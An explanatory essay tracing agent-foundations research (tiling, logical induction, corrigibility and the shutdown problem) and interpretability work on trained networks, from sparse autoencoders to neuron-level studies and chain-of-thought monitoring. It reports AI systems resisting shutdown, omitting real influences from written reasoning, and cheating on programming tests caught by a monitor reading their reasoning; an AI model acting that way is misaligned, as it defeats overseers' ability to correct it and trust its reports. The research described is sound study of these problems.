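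An agent that trusts its own proof system too freely has a different problem, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent has to press a button at some time, but it doesn't matter when. Today's agent knows that tomorrow's agent will act only on a proof that someone will eventually press the button. It concludes that someone will, and leaves the job for tomorrow. Tomorrow's agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

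In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar programmed a related form of self-trust into HOL, a system for writing and checking proofs. A reviewer observed that they had not yet tried it on a program that updates itself. Nate Soares agreed, and said that building real AI systems out of theorem provers was "in no way the goal". He wanted people who verify software to develop tools that work for programs that change. Two years later, while working on something else, he found a solution to the original tiling problem. He wrote in a 2018 update that a paper would be out soon, or at least eventually.

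The most obvious objection is that people trust themselves without proving anything. One reviewer thought an AI would probably avoid the obstacle if it used probabilities and the kind of evidence people have about their own reliability. Soares mostly agreed, but he didn't think anyone had worked out in detail how such an AI should reason. This was one of the gaps MIRI was trying to fill.

### MIRI's 2014 research agenda

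The tiling problem became part of a larger plan, which Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They wanted to know how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goal it has, how to specify a good goal, and how to make the agent help its programmers fix their mistakes. They compared the field to computer chess before 1950. Edgar Allan Poe had argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. Claude Shannon later described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can complete that search, but programmers could then understand practical chess programs as approximations to the ideal player. MIRI hoped to find a similar ideal for general intelligence.

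One topic was how an agent should model a world that contains it, a problem that *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) later restated. Traditional theories put the agent outside its environment and let it model that environment in every detail. A real agent is smaller than the world it is part of, so it cannot model that world in every detail, and it must treat itself as one more physical object. Its goals must also still apply when its models change. For example, if programmers define "diamond" by an arrangement of atoms, and the AI replaces its atomic physics with quantum physics, it has to work out what now counts as a diamond.

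#### Logical uncertainty

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a box containing a complicated machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone with complete plans of the machine may still not know which chute the ball will fall into, because working it out would take too long. Similarly, an AI with the source code of a smarter successor may not know what the successor will do.

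In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed a standard for reasoning in such cases, the *logical induction criterion*. It treats the reasoner's probability for each mathematical statement as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. Traders buy and sell tickets at these prices while a slow but reliable process keeps proving statements. The reasoner meets the criterion if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. At any moment, a trader's tickets may have any value still consistent with the proofs so far.

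Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a particular distant digit of π is 7, and the reasoner keeps pricing such tickets at 20 cents. As far as anyone can tell, a tenth of the digits are 7s. A trader who sells one ticket for each of a thousand such digits takes in $200, pays out about $100, and can repeat this forever. A reasoner that meets the criterion must therefore lower its price towards 10 cents, even though each digit is already fixed.

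Garrabrant and colleagues also found an algorithm that meets the criterion, though it is far too slow to use. MIRI already had one method that respected logical relations between statements and another that learned patterns like the frequency of 7s. Soares wrote that the simple versions did not work together, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction. The result also bears on self-trust. A logical inductor can't prove that its theory is consistent, but it becomes almost certain that no proof up to an enormous length will produce a contradiction.

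#### Decision theory

To choose the best action, an agent has to consider what would happen if it took each available action. This is difficult if the agent is a deterministic program, because it will take only one of them. Soares and Fallenstein's example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that uses standard causal reasoning against an exact copy of itself treats the copy's choice as fixed and defects, although the copy is bound to make the same choice. Soares and Fallenstein worried that this kind of reasoning might be good enough for a superintelligence and still lead it to act badly, even with the right goal.

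Löb's theorem turned out to be useful when two programs can read each other's code and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If there is a proof that both cooperate, then both do. The programs' theory can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate, and they do.

#### Corrigibility and value learning

A *corrigible* agent accepts correction even when it could avoid it. MIRI studied a small version of this called the shutdown problem. If an agent values finishing its job at 100 and being off at 0, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the off switch. If the programmers raise the value of being off to 150, it has a reason to press the switch itself. They could try to make both values 100, which is roughly what Stuart Armstrong proposed under the name *utility indifference*. The agent then has no reason to interfere with the switch, but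 it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to give its successor one. In an email that Soares published with his comments, Yudkowsky wrote that Armstrong's proposal had "completely failed to work" but was still progress, because people could now see what a better one had to do.

Soares and Fallenstein also criticised an idea close to Yudkowsky's from 2001. An AI that is uncertain about its goal has a reason to learn from its programmers. But if they have made a mistake in how it handles that uncertainty, the AI has a reason to stop them from fixing it. Causal validity semantics was supposed to solve this problem, which was still open in 2014.

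Value learning was the part of the agenda about what the agent should want. Nobody could write down "beneficial behaviour" precisely enough, so the agent would have to learn what to value. Hibbard and Yudkowsky's argument about smiles had already shown that this could go wrong in many ways. The other parts of the agenda would not help directly, since an agent can pursue a bad goal as reliably as a good one.

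### Removing confusion

According to Soares's 2018 update, MIRI worked on these problems to achieve what it called *deconfusion*, which means getting to where "you can think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". It did not expect the solutions to tell anyone directly how to build a safe AGI. Soares gave the example of infinity. When he was ten, it puzzled him that infinity plus eight is still infinity, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were no clearer about it. By twenty he had learned concepts that later mathematicians had worked out, and it no longer puzzled him.

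By this standard, logical induction was a success because it gives at least a hint of what people mean when they call an unproved mathematical claim "probably" true. MIRI adopted the standard before deep learning had succeeded. In 2016, Soares wrote that practical advanced AI would "almost certainly not be logic-based". He used logic because it was the best tool mathematicians had for making statements about what programs do. In the email, Yudkowsky expected only simple core ideas, not complicated proofs, to carry over to real AI systems.

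*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes this research as one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches to AI safety. Part of the controversy comes from conflating two arguments for it. The first is that it will produce an exact theory for engineers to build from, in which case a theory that does not fit neural networks is a failure. The second is that it will clarify concepts, which such a theory may still do, although it is much harder to tell whether it has.

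### Would an AGI reason in a way that anyone had specified?

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed five papers and results that MIRI considered among its best. The reviewers included eight outside academics and four technical advisers, among them Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. They generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, though Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was a notable exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to one to three years' work by an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress.

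The advisers' doubts about relevance were more serious. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. Ten years later, that is close to what has happened. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year it had considered. It called its judgement of the agenda's relevance particularly tentative, and it wanted to support unusual approaches in a field with few researchers. Open Philanthropy (2017) then recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years.

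Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, explained his doubts in 2017 after spending more than 100 hours on MIRI's case. He agreed that people should worry about an advanced AI if no description of how it worked gave them confidence in it. But he thought early advanced AI would probably learn how to reason, and that MIRI's theories would not describe what it learned. He knew of no case in which a complete axiomatic description had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. Engineers had not been able to use AIXI, a well-known mathematical ideal of a reasoning agent, to do either.

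Dewey preferred to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. He argued, following Christiano, that such a system would not have to understand people perfectly. Even a vague understanding would be enough to know that people would not approve of it killing its user, and a system that is roughly right would ask for guidance and could improve from there. Dewey estimated about a 20% chance that MIRI's research, once mature, would help significantly if there were little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance allowing for the alternatives.

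Soares replied that he didn't expect an AGI to need code that was free of bugs or proven safe. He worried about early design choices that look small but are hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Decades later, that decision was still a major source of security holes. Soares thought a theory of good reasoning would help designers avoid similar mistakes, as probability theory already helps people who work on machine learning.

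Soares had also answered a reviewer who expected AI to run on rules of thumb. He wrote that if a rule of thumb approximates a method that does not work, the approximation probably won't work very well either. This is a reasonable warning about self-trust in general, but it helps only if someone can say which method a trained network approximates.

Soares did not dispute the forecast that people would probably lack a principled understanding of early smarter-than-human AI. He thought he was more pessimistic than the advisers about aligning an AI without such understanding, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. He was too hopeful about basic research. Whether his pessimism about alignment was justified is still in dispute. Dewey's argument about vague understanding does not settle it, because emergent misalignment suggests that a model can have that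 understanding and still act against it.

### What a trained network lacks

The theorems about tiling assume three things that a trained network does not have:

| The theorems assume | In a trained network |
|---|---|
| a stated theory T, with listed axioms and rules | Weights turn inputs into outputs. Nobody has listed axioms, and no rule separates valid steps from invalid ones. |
| a stated goal, or a *utility function* that gives each outcome a value | The loss is in the training program. The network may have an inner objective, but nobody has written it down. |
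| a proof before every change | Gradient descent changes the weights whenever this lowers the loss on the current examples. |

The loan network from the first section shows what can happen without the proof. One training step on the applicant with heavy debt and a steady job raised the weight on B from 0.5 to 0.563. Two more steps on the same applicant raise it to about 0.68. As it rises, the score of the applicant with a late payment, little debt and a steady job goes from −0.20 to 0.09, so the network starts approving an applicant it used to refuse. A rule allowing only changes that provably preserve "refuse everyone with a late payment" would block the third step. With eight possible applicants, a programmer could enforce this rule by recalculating the table. Nobody can write the corresponding rule for whether a language model "keeps the right goal", let alone check it after every step.

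The theorems also assume that the agent itself chooses whether to build a successor, whereas in ordinary training a separate program changes the network. The theorems could become more relevant if AI systems took over the design and training of their successors, but those systems would still need a goal that someone could state.

### Agent foundations in 2025 and 2026

More recent work replaces proofs with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust without mentioning a theory T. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. This definition covers an AI's trust in its future self, people's trust in an AI, and corrigibility, because an AI that trusted people in this sense would not want to interfere with their decision to shut it down. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Armstrong with the observation that Löb's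 theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. That removes the specific obstacle from 2013, though Soares and Fallenstein had warned that many similar problems carry over into early probabilistic logics.

Some agents would want to rewrite themselves because of how they make decisions. In one standard example, someone who can predict the agent perfectly flips a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45, which is half of $100 minus half of $10. But an agent that decides after seeing heads will keep its $10, so if it had the chance beforehand, it would rewrite itself into one that pays.

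*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed, removes this reason for rewriting. The agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew how the coin would land, so it pays. Demski and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent to doing so. If results depend only on what the agent does, and not on how it thinks, then for any plan that involves self-modification, another plan produces the same behaviour without it.

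They acknowledge that the proof avoids the difficulty the Vingean principle describes. It works for an agent that chooses its responses to every possible situation in one enormous calculation, so the agent never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee. For a more realistic agent that chooses one response at a time, they first prove the result by assuming that its separate choices never work against each other. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and then look for something better.

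Demski and colleagues give trained networks as one reason for their work, since a powerful AI might get access to its own "neural weights" and change them. Their mathematics describes a simpler agent, with a stated utility function and stated beliefs, in which a modification replaces the response to particular situations. In a network, changing one weight can alter the response to a great many inputs at once, as the loan example showed. Demski and colleagues write that such results have a long way to go before they can give significant practical advice.

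Checking a proof before each change is already practical for some ordinary programs. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a system that can modify the interpreter that runs its programs, but only through a "gate" that requires a proof. A language model may propose the change and write the proof. A small, separate program checks the model's work, so nobody has to trust the model. Amin mentions Lenat's Eurisko, which Yudkowsky thought should have had an improvement counter, as an early self-modifying system that nobody could keep under control.

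In Amin's example, the interpreter at first assigns no meaning to a number used as an operation. A proposed change makes "2 applied to 3 and 4" mean multiplication, so the answer is 24. The gate accepts this change because there is a proof that programs that already worked, such as 1 + 2, still give the same results. It rejects a change that would double every numerical answer, since no such proof exists. The gate can avoid the Löbian obstacle here because it checks one definite property of one change and does not have to establish that everything a successor might prove is true.

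This comes closer than the tiling papers to a working version of the original rule, and it shows that a language model can take part without anyone understanding its weights. But the safeguard protects only the interpreter, not the model. Amin's gate can compare old and new results because programmers have defined exactly what the interpreter should do. A similar gate for changes to a network's weights would require an equally exact statement of what the network should keep doing.

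## How readable engineered systems and trained networks are

A network that had learned a bad inner objective would be less dangerous if its builders could look inside and find that objective. In 2011 Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted AI systems to be "transparent to inspection" as well as powerful. They imagined a loan applicant whom every bank turns down, perhaps because people with the same first name often fail to repay, and nobody can find out why, even in principle. For this reason, they preferred decision trees and Bayesian networks to neural networks in their mortgage example.

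That is sound advice for a bank, but an AGI would have to know far more than a loan program does. It is much less clear that an AGI made of decision trees or logical rules would be readable.

### The ranking of 2013

In MIRI's 2013 survey of transparency, Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, summarised the common view that logic-based systems are usually easier to inspect than statistical ones, and that neural networks and evolved programs are among the hardest. But the methods easiest to inspect also tended to be the least capable. He suggested that people who wanted safe AI could put extra money into transparent methods and into tools for making opaque methods clearer.

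He was not sure the ranking would hold for an AGI. A logical system with 200 rules might be easier to follow than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but that may not be true with 100,000 of each. A Bayesian network can at least assign a probability to a statement, which a set of rules often can't. He also wondered how much of a system's clarity comes from the tools for inspecting it, and whether the categories meant much, since people can write the same probabilistic model in either form.

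In the discussion of MIRI's survey on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that querying a Bayesian network about X works only if people know which part of it represents X. Another used quicksort, a common sorting method, to show how inspection can reveal problems that testing misses. Quicksort is fast on almost every list, so a tester who tries 1,000 random lists will probably find nothing wrong. But a few arrangements make it extremely slow, and an attacker who reads the code can construct one. For a million items, the worst case takes about 500 billion comparisons, while a typical case takes fewer than 30 million. An AI that misbehaves only in rare situations could also pass ordinary tests.

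A third commenter asked how sure Muehlhauser was that a transparent program could be powerful enough to be a Friendly AI. No readable system since then has come close to the abilities of trained networks, so there seems to be little reason to be confident that one could be.

### Proving things about a network without reading it

Neural networks do not rank last on every measure. In 2014 Muehlhauser interviewed the Italian engineer Armando Tacchella (*Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*). Tacchella and his colleague Luca Pulina had proved limits on the output of small trained networks by working with ranges of inputs instead of single ones.

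The loan network is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose the applicant has a late payment (L = 1), and let D and J take any value from 0 to 1, so that the applicant's debts can be moderately heavy and their job fairly steady.

1. A is 1.8 + 0.9D − 0.8J, which is always between 1.0 and 2.7.
2. B is 0.9 − 0.5D + 0.7J, which is always between 0.4 and 1.6.
3. The score is highest when A is as low as possible and B as high as possible. That gives −1.4 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.4 = −0.20.

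The score is always below zero, so the network rejects every such applicant, including the in-between cases that the table of eight left out. When the ranges are too loose to settle a question, the computer splits them into smaller ones and tries again, though it may run out of time before it settles the question.

Muehlhauser asked whether such a proof makes a network more transparent. Tacchella replied that it does not show which rule a given neuron implements, though a failed proof does point to inputs where the network misbehaves. A successful proof establishes one property of the network without making the network more readable. The method also works only for properties that people can write down as a range of numbers, and nobody can do that for "pursues the right goal".

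Handwritten programs can rarely be proved correct as a whole either. CICS, IBM's transaction-processing system, is a well-known success for formal methods, but according to MIRI's survey, its engineers applied them to only about a tenth of the system.

### Names that the program does not use

Much of a program's readability comes from the names its programmers chose. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, made fun of colleagues who took such names too seriously. A program might record that happiness is a state of mind by linking a symbol called HAPPINESS to another called STATE-OF-MIND. If a programmer renames the second symbol G1073, the program works exactly as before, but the link no longer looks much like knowledge about happiness. Yudkowsky made the same point about "hamburger" and "chair".

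According to Envisioning's *Wishful mnemonics* (2026), McDermott used the term "wishful mnemonics" for component names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which researchers chose without evidence that the components did what the names implied. This is awkward for the early plans, because a designed AI might have a component labelled GOAL while its behaviour depended mostly on something else.

John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, applied the argument to all the supposedly readable methods. His example is a small diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a pavement wet and therefore slippery. The mathematics would be the same if the labels were random strings, or if the diagram described how well someone sleeps. Working out what an unlabelled node stands for is the same job as doing so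 for a neuron, and Wentworth thought people were no better at it with nodes than with neurons. He suggested it was lucky that deep learning was winning, since nobody looking at an unlabelled network is likely to think they understand it.

Wentworth is right about labels, but he doesn't separate knowing what a system's variables stand for from knowing how it reaches its decisions. Without its labels, the loan tree's first question becomes "Is x₁ equal to 1? If yes, refuse." The reader can't tell that x₁ means a missed payment, but can still follow how the tree reaches every decision and see that x₁ = 1 alone is enough for a refusal. In the trained network, even a reader who knows what L, D and J mean has to do arithmetic to discover this. People can also keep a label accurate, as when a bank clerk checks the payment records before filling in x₁. That works for inputs and for parts that people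 design, but not for the many concepts an AGI would have to learn for itself.

A reviewer of Wentworth's post agreed with the point but thought the title too strong. The reviewer argued that a method that solves a problem with 5 unlabelled numbers is more readable than deep learning that needs 5,000, but that the difference hardly matters between a trillion and a quadrillion, because neither is readable. Another commenter expected flexible probabilistic models to need about as many numbers as neural networks, except where people understand a process well enough to simplify it or the data are too noisy to support anything better than a simple model.

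Collections of far fewer than a trillion rules became hard to manage. XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out the parts for each customer's computer, had about 6,200 rules by 1987, and roughly half of them changed every year. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that year that XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming harder to change. Cyc, the project to enter common sense by hand, is far larger. In a 2025 history of the project, Yuxi Liu wrote that it had about 30 million statements and had taken about 2,000 person-years of work. Someone who read one statement every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need more than 28 years to finish.

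Logic still has one advantage at this size. A logical system can list the statements it used to reach a conclusion, so a person checking one answer may have to read twenty statements instead of 30 million. A network provides nothing comparable with its answer.

### The case that networks are the best available

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn went further than Wentworth in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), which argues that today's networks may be the most readable kind of general intelligence that people can build. (A matrix is a grid of numbers, the form in which software stores a network's weights.) The argument has three parts:

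- **Generality may require networks.** Evolution produced intelligent animals only by connecting huge numbers of simple units. Engineers spent decades on other designs, and simple networks then overtook them within a few years. 1a3orn does not consider this a proof.
- **Other networks would be worse.** Units that fire at separate moments, as brain cells do, are harder to analyse than units that all update in step. In analog hardware, even measuring the strength of a connection could be a major task.
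- **The world is complicated.** People can write about anything that exists or could exist, so any system that predicted human writing as well as GPT-4 would have to represent an enormous amount. 1a3orn predicts that it would be hard to read at first, whatever its form.

The third part is persuasive about knowledge. An AGI has to know that tyres are usually black and look brown when muddy, and millions of similar facts. Programmers could enter them all, which is the approach Cyc took, or the AI could learn them, in which case nobody has chosen how it stores them. Yudkowsky's own 2002 plan had the AI learn its concepts.

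The early planners mainly wanted to know what an AGI was trying to do and how it drew conclusions, so they did not need to be able to read everything it knew. A designed AGI could in principle have had a short goal and a method of choosing actions that its makers understood, both separate from a picture of the world too tangled for them to read. A language model stores its knowledge and whatever serves as its goal in the same weights, and nobody knows how to separate them.

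This is a better argument for designed AI than the 2013 ranking, but it has a gap. A goal such as "don't harm people" has to refer to people, so the designers would need to find the AI's concept of a person in the tangled part and check that it matched theirs. Doing so would still take less work than reading the whole system.

1a3orn compares people who call networks inscrutable to an astronomer in 1600 who despairs of making sense of Tycho Brahe's tables of the planets. Kepler soon used those tables to work out his laws. The comparison is encouraging, but a language model may not follow a few simple laws as the planets do.

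### How a sparse autoencoder works

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. The natural place to start is a single neuron, an intermediate value like A or B in the loan network. For years, interpreting neurons individually looked hopeless because many of them responded to things that seemed unrelated. One neuron in an early image network, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

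The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each. *The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Neuron 1 therefore responds to both cats and chairs. Ten thousand neurons form about 50 million pairs, so pairs could represent many more concepts than single neurons could.

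A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It takes the list of neuron activities at one moment, x, and works in two steps:

Encode: f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

Decode: x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Here f is a new and usually much longer list of numbers, called *features*, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from them. W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are the autoencoder's own weights, which gradient descent adjusts to lower this loss:

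Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the features)

The first term is the *reconstruction error*, the total squared difference between the original activities and the rebuilt ones. The second is the *sparsity penalty*, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features. λ (lambda) sets the penalty's weight. Researchers also fix the length of each feature's pattern in W₂, since the autoencoder could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the features and enlarging the patterns to compensate.

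Suppose a network has only two neurons, a and b. Their activities are (1, 0) when it sees a cat, (0, 1) for bread and (0.6, 0.8) for a chair. An autoencoder with three features could learn to encode them like this:

cat = max(0, a − b)

chair = max(0, 3a + 4b − 4)

bread = max(0, b − 2a)

The decoder sets a to cat + 0.6 × chair, and b to bread + 0.8 × chair. When the input is a chair, the chair feature is 1 and the cat and bread features are 0, so the decoder rebuilds the activities (0.6, 0.8) exactly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.10. A mixture of 0.6 cat and 0.8 bread would rebuild them just as well, but with a loss of 0.14. The penalty therefore favours the answer a person would give, that there is one chair and no cat or bread.

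The method relies on few concepts being active at once. If the input contains a cat next to some bread and the network's activities are (1, 1), the autoencoder's chair feature comes out as 3 and its cat and bread features as 0. This wrongly indicates a chair, and the reconstruction error is 2.6. Such collisions are rarer in real networks because they have thousands of neurons.

Researchers label a feature after finding it. They collect the texts or images that activate it most, guess what these have in common, and test the guess by turning the feature up or down. These tests address Wentworth's complaint about labels by checking whether a feature does what its label implies.

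### What the autoencoders found, and where they failed

In 2023, Anthropic researchers used this method on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. A year later they extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers turned it up to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

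Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) went on to trace how features influence one another. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin" after an intermediate step that it never wrote down, in which features for Texas became active. When they replaced those features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

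Researchers could not read networks this way in 2013, but they can still do it only in selected cases. They got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each took hours of work, even when the prompt was only a few dozen words long. The explanations also describe a stand-in for the network. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction in 2024, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Researchers can't read whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and that might include what they most want to find.

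In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoders with a simpler method, the *linear probe*, for detecting users with harmful intentions from a model's internal activity. A linear probe is a weighted sum of neuron activities, fitted to labelled examples. It did the job almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, while detectors that used the autoencoder's features did clearly worse on those. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, and in December it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with a measurable effect on safety.

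The comparison is a little unfair to the autoencoders, because a probe finds only what someone has thought to label, whereas an autoencoder might reveal something unexpected. That may be why researchers haven't abandoned them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still describes them as a valuable tool and reports on a version that averages a model's activity over a whole conversation turn.

### Training a network to be easier to read

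In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried a different approach. They trained small language models in which nearly every weight was zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They looked for the smallest part of each model that could do a simple task, such as closing quoted text in a program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These parts were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well, and people could follow some of them from beginning to end.

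This result counts against 1a3orn's claim that the difficulty comes from the subject matter rather than the structure, since both kinds of model were trained on the same sort of text. However, the more readable kind needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of similar ability. If computing power grew fourfold a year, as it did from 2012 to 2020, a company that accepted even the 100-fold increase would fall more than three years behind.

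### Reading single neurons again

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argued in October 2026 that researchers had given up on single neurons too soon. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had earlier studied neurons at OpenAI. A project he started there found in 2023 that only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In a small Anthropic model that year, the typical neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the person rating it couldn't even guess what it did.

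Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The models, tools and definitions have all changed since 2023, so the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. He calls the figures preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis, and says the exact percentage depends on what counts as one job.

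He also suggests that a neuron starts with one function and branches out into related ones during training, which he calls *recursive generalization*. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think its functions were unrelated. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both. If his explanation is right, it helps people understand how training works as well as read the trained network.

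The best evidence that a network's structure affects its readability comes from image networks. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early network, made sense to the people who first studied it. Cammarata found that 99–100% of last-layer neurons made sense after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change to the network's size or training data. This time, the more readable version did not have to be weaker.

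Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed up with measurements on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Cammarata was one of the group. For each piece of text, they switched off the 92.2% of neuron activations that were weakest, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in two ways:

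- A second AI used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is a fairly easy test, because a vague description like "boats" would often be good enough.
- The researchers switched a neuron off and used the description to imitate its missing activity, word by word, where the neuron was strongly active. This undid 73% of the damage that it was possible to undo.

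The second test is harder and more impressive. They still found some neurons that do have unrelated jobs.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study at Anthropic, looked at what neurons do to a model's output, whereas earlier work had mostly looked at what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" for two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. They also found that a single fact is usually spread over many neurons, most of which represent something related to it.

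If neurons are this clear, researchers may often not need the second network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder do. Reading the neurons directly also avoids the reconstruction error, because the neurons are part of the model.

The MIT Technology Review article, as *Media Monitor* summarises it, quotes Chris Potts of Stanford, who thinks the essay is little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks people can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside a leading model, a much lower estimate than Cammarata's. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) admired the work but pointed out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether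 it applies to those companies' unpublished designs.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. A person who wanted to follow how it chose a single word would therefore have much more to read.

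Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because they measure different things. Someone can describe what each neuron does without knowing what the neurons do together. In the loan network, A rises with late payments and heavy debt, and B rises with a steady job. Those descriptions are decent, but they leave out that the network never approves anyone with a late payment. That rule depends on the exact weights, and it took a calculation to establish. A language model's goal, if it has one, is likely to be spread over far more neurons than this.

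Partial reading may already be useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as Google DeepMind had found with autoencoders. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, and helped explain why most of the methods the researchers tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide it instead of removing it. An ordinary test of the model's answers could easily have missed that.

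Renewed optimism about neurons has not revived the ambition to fully understand how networks work. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December that Anthropic's team used to have this goal. The team now focuses on research that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

### Models that reason in writing

The most readable thing about a modern language model is the reasoning it writes out before answering a hard question, often at length and mostly in ordinary language. Its builders added this step to improve its answers. The result is close to the readable record of an AI's thoughts that Yudkowsky suggested in 2001. As he expected, it helps only if the model writes down the thoughts that matter.

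Early tests suggested that language models' written explanations often omit influences on their answers. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints to the answer in their questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

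Anthropic's tracing work found a similar mismatch in arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the size of the total along one path and worked out its last digit along another. When asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. McDermott's phrase "wishful mnemonic" applies here too, and according to Envisioning, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has revived it to describe how people talk about a model's "reasoning" text. Calling the text "reasoning" doesn't prove that the model reached its answer that way.

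Yet written reasoning has been very useful for catching misbehaviour. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by making tests pass without solving the problem. The model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read this reasoning, compared with 60% when it could see only the actions.

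The results differ because the tasks differ. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, so leaving the hint out of its reasoning doesn't hurt its performance. Complicated cheating takes several steps, and a model that can't work them all out internally has to write some of them down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that written reasoning is worth monitoring more because of this need than because of any honesty on the model's part.

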